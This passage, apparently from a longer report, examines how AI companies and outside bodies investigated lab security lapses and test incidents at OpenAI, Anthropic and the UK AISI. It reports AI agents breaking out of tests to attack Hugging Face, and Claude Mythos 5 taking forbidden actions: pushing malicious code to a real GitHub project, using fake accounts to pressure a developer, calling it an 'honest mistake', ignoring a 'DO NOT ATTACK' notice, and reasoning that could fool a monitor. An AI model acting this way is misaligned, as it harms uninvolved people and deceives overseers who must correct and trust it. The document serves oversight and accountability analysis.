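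Companies may also write less down if they expect an investigator to read it. For the NTSB, a law addresses this problem by keeping its reports out of lawsuits for damages, and an AI investigator could have the same protection. It would also need protection from politicians, since the government ended the Cyber Safety Review Board's last inquiry by dismissing the board's members.

Some officials didn't wait for a new agency. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued a subpoena with a deadline of September 14, according to Inzonex's *Alabama subpoenas OpenAI*. He can compel answers, but he is enforcing consumer protection and deceptive trade laws, so his investigators must ask whether OpenAI misled people as well as whether it contained its models. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, gave the company until October 1 to answer 16 questions and hand over records of how it handles rogue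 AI activity. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reports that Hawley called it reckless to keep testing after the warning signs. The METR and Redwood investigators had no mandate to examine the decision to keep testing.

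## Staff warnings and the security of model weights

Two OpenAI employees warned executives about the company's testing months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, describes emails in which the two worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees say the company added no safeguards.

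The people who judged this warning were also responsible for the release date, so their position was much like that of the head of the benefits programme who chooses her own assessor. They could have believed the employees and still decided that a delay would be worse. The attack later proved the employees right, because OpenAI's monitoring missed it while it was happening. The employees' emails don't contradict OpenAI's statement that the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't known about the agents' message board, but executives had been told that the monitoring might miss something like it.

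OpenAI told The New York Times that it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it isn't a neutral party, but its reporters had read the messages.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

An earlier warning at OpenAI was about theft. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher there, wrote an internal memo, "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", arguing that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. According to a Reuters investigation that NDTV published in November 2026, he showed it to some board members after an outsider had hacked into OpenAI and taken details about its GPT-4 model. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack messaging channels open to the whole company.

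OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, he said the supposed leak was a planning document on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He also said that OpenAI had formally warned him for taking his memo to the board and had told him the memo was a major reason for firing him. OpenAI said that the concerns he raised hadn't led to his departure and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

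Sharing a document outside the company and annoying its leaders could both have contributed, and the public record doesn't show how much each mattered. Neither account shows whether China could have gained access. OpenAI's remark about the Slack channels is less reassuring than it sounds, because if the hacker found details about GPT-4 there, the company had let all its staff read them.

### Complaints about the code store

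Employees had been complaining about security since before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that staff had taken their worries to senior leaders and the board. Some of those employees came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

One of their complaints resembles that of the engineer who thinks too many people can copy her company's model weights. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single store, or "monorepo", so anyone with access to it could read details of projects unrelated to their own work. The store's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them. Three people also said OpenAI hadn't regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes for testing models. Employees often modified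 these tools and didn't always test the changes for security problems.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, that the monorepo doesn't contain the weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. The answer about the weights may well be true, but the employees were complaining about code and research notes. A rival who stole those could learn how to build a similar model without taking the weights.

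Two criminal cases suggest AI companies have reason to worry about their own staff. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology for China's benefit. In October federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an AI tool meant for employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. The charge has not yet been proved in court.

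### Hacktron's way in

In July 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron got into OpenAI's monorepo from outside. *Hackers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI*, a Wall Street Journal story published by Mint, reports that they found a flaw in how the software behind OpenAI's public discussion forum handled certain image files. They tried to get Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to write code that would exploit the flaw, without success. Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day it had written working code.

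The researchers found tokens, the strings of characters that keep a user signed in, on the forum's server. The tokens also worked on ChatGPT, and some belonged to OpenAI employees whose accounts had access to the company's code repository. To prove they had access, the researchers proposed a harmless change to a document in the repository, then stopped and reported the flaws.

OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours and paid the researchers $6,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*. But Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, wrote to them that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised.

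The Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit, also had trouble getting its report read. In September it told OpenAI about a bug that exposed a user's entire chat history on a compromised device. Patrick Wardle of the foundation said the report languished in the official reward programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. They responded well and OpenAI fixed the bug, but a researcher without contacts at OpenAI might have waited much longer.

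Hacktron's intrusion supports part of what the staff had said, because its researchers needed only a hijacked employee account to open the monorepo. The intrusion doesn't show how many other accounts could open it, and people familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Journal that they didn't think the weights were stored in it. OpenAI's own review of the intrusion found only "limited reads" of information about private code and changes to it. That fits the researchers' statement that they stopped early, though only the company has seen the full logs.

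After the two July break-ins, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to defence. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said they "found a number of serious issues and we fixed them". These were OpenAI's own staff, so the company already had people who could find serious flaws, but they were assigned to other work until August.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In September 2026 OpenAI's security team asked three outspoken safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. A Wall Street Journal story in Mint reports that the company suspected them of leaking information about its models' internal designs. OpenAI fired all three a week later.

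Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped METR examine the Hugging Face attack, as the suspected go-between. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters, and the three researchers deny sharing any outside the company. OpenAI had approved some of their contact with him. The company had put Korbak on the team that worked with METR, and Balesni says he had permission to discuss a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable. Korbak says he had complained internally that METR wouldn't get enough access.

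OpenAI says it fired the researchers for breaking "clear policies for handling sensitive information", not for speaking out. They say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Some of them had used disappearing messages on the app Signal, which Korbak calls a basic security practice. OpenAI said it hadn't approved the app, but that using Signal wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

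A company that wants to protect its designs has to investigate leaks, and an employee who raises concerns may also have leaked something. The missing messages make the case harder to judge from outside, because they could have cleared the three researchers or incriminated them. But the investigators worked for the company the researchers had been criticising, and the company hasn't published the investigators' evidence. An outside investigator could have read the same material and reported whether it supported the dismissals without revealing any designs.

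Wang's case includes a security complaint of her own. She says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access to it, and the company hadn't. She says she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself.

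Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but employees who watched these events could become more cautious without knowing who was right. METR's inquiries depend on staff talking freely, so OpenAI would do well to write down exactly what staff may tell an evaluator and how, as Korbak has asked AI companies to do.

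### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's claim that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable". According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes while assuring the public that it strictly controlled its tests.

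The most specific new allegation in the complaint is that OpenAI acknowledged to state investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The gap could be damning or fairly innocent, depending on what counts as losing control. The total might include both an agent that briefly reached one website and an agent that broke into another company. Without descriptions of the other 50 or so incidents, readers can't tell whether OpenAI left out anything serious.

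Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, less than seven weeks before it filed the lawsuit. METR and Redwood couldn't have demanded a list of incidents during their inquiry. But Bonta is suing the company, so he has reason to make the figures look as bad as possible.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said California's lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports that followed the attack (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The state wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices, make it give up any profits from those practices and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. A trial could test the allegations with documents and sworn testimony, including about what executives told employees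 who warned them. The claims concern how OpenAI tested its models and described its safety practices, so even a win for the state might reveal little about who can copy the model weights.

### Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic

Anthropic has had a public warning from an employee too. As the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна reports in *Пробили захист за 12 годин*, a developer resigned in September 2026 and criticised the company for discussing critical work on ordinary messaging services such as Slack. In early October, a start-up called Cathedral Systems told Anthropic that it had been reading some of the company's Slack messages.

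Former DOGE staff founded Cathedral, which tested Anthropic's defences under a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Its researchers spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. They then turned to the business software that Anthropic buys from other firms, and their AI agents found a way in within 12 hours. This gave them access to Slack messages, some about advanced models, as well as meeting transcripts and salary information.

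Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but described it as limited. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, the company said Cathedral had reached some sales, personnel and IT systems but no source code or model weights. It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its data access to a minimum, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a Washington Post report.

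Cathedral sells cybersecurity services and has contracts with three federal agencies, so an alarming report could win it customers. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had reason to calm investors. Alex Stamos, who runs security at the AI company Cognition, examined Cathedral's findings and called them serious. He thought they showed a gap in how Anthropic deals with its software suppliers.

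The two companies agree that outsiders got in and read internal messages, but the conclusion that the model weights were out of reach is Anthropic's own. It is plausible, since there is no reason to store model weights in a salary system, but an intruder who reads enough internal messages may learn who has access to the weights.

### Two reports on one incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) usually examines other organisations' models. In July 2026 it had to investigate one of its own tests, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked people who were not involved in the exercise. AISI had asked the model to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had left internet access on and some safety filters off to see everything the model could do.

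In the worst case, Mythos 5 failed to solve the task by permitted means, then submitted malicious code to a real developer's project on the code-sharing site GitHub and created fake accounts to press the developer to accept it. When another developer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake" and tried to add the code again. The developer never accepted it, and AISI found no real harm. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 forbidden actions that AISI found in 122 runs of seven models.

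AISI and Anthropic both published analyses of the model's behaviour on October 23. AISI's is *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), and Anthropic's is *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

| | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What it was responsible for | The test | The model |
| How it studied the attack | Resumed the task in a simulation, with added evidence that the target was real | Replayed the task from one point in the record |
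| What Mythos 5 did | Attacked in every sample, even with 16 pieces of added evidence | Attacked in 83% of replays, against 0–13% for three other models |
| Why newer models behaved better | They may have recognised that they were being tested | Better training may have helped |

Kumari reports Anthropic's replay figures in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The figures make Anthropic's own model look bad, which is a reason to believe them. Anthropic's and AISI's analyses differ over the newer models, where Anthropic's explanation favours its current products. AISI's explanation is awkward for AISI, because a test is less useful if models can recognise it.

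AISI went further and added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary of earlier work that the model read before continuing. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. In separate runs, the researchers gave the model summaries with the added evidence and asked it about the attack instead of letting it resume the task. It often answered that attacking would harm a real person, but it attacked when it resumed from the same kind of summary.

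The two analyses weren't fully separate. A small group at each organisation could read the unredacted records, and the two teams discussed their findings as they worked, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had never spoken. The organisations agreed to share the records with METR for another review.

Both analyses are about the model. AISI's is an external review of Mythos 5, but it does not cover the security of AISI's own test, which AISI handled separately. AISI disclosed that some of the test's instructions had wrongly put off limits the network needed for the intended solution, and it has stopped allowing internet access in tests of this kind. But AISI itself decided what had gone wrong and whether the fixes were good enough.

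Anthropic also said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. That is hard to take on trust. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that, after an earlier Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed the attack because the model's false reasoning made it look acceptable. The two statements may refer to different monitors, and METR could ask Anthropic to run each monitor on the records.

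The prospect of a review by METR had already improved one of Anthropic's own investigations. In July the company searched about 141,000 records of tests and found three cases of Claude breaking into real systems. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering records for METR in August noticed a set that the search had missed, and found a fourth case from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. METR hadn't yet examined anything, but preparing for its review required Anthropic's staff to assemble a complete set of records.

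### What outsiders have established about the weights

The RAND scale that Google DeepMind uses to grade its security dates from 2024 and has five levels.

| Level | Attackers it could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and dishonest insiders |
| 4 | Most ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | Most of those agencies' top-priority operations |

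The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* places the leading AI companies at about level 3. This is its author's own judgement, and the essay cites no outside test that confirms it. The essay lists several lapses at Anthropic that spring. In April, for example, unauthorised users reportedly reached the unreleased Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but whoever manages contractors' access may manage other permissions too.

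Even level 3 may overstate the protection against insiders. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against employees who already had access to systems that process the weights. The engineer's complaint was about these employees. An outside assessor could have found that Anthropic fully met the standard without objecting to several hundred employees having this access.

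There is little independent evidence about the security of the weights. Hacktron and Cathedral showed that outsiders could get into other systems at OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither result shows that the weights are safe, because Hacktron stopped deliberately and Cathedral's work began with business software. METR, Redwood and AISI studied how models behaved or how fast research was moving. None of these five has published an assessment of who can copy either company's weights, so the assurance that nobody has stolen them comes from the companies.

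OpenAI and Anthropic pay outside auditors for general security reports, known as SOC 2, on their commercial services. Companies normally show the full reports only to customers who agree to keep them confidential. An auditor may check how a company grants and removes access, but a clean SOC 2 report doesn't establish that the company meets a RAND security level, and the public can't use it to find out how many people can copy a model.

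Suppose a company hired a team to attack its systems. If the team copied the weights using only the methods of a criminal gang, the company would clearly be below level 3. If the team failed, that would be decent evidence for level 3 but much weaker evidence for level 5, because a foreign intelligence service can spend years getting one of its own people hired. The engineer's question is easier to answer. An assessor could count the accounts that can copy the weights, check the list against the storage system's settings, and publish the total without naming the account holders.
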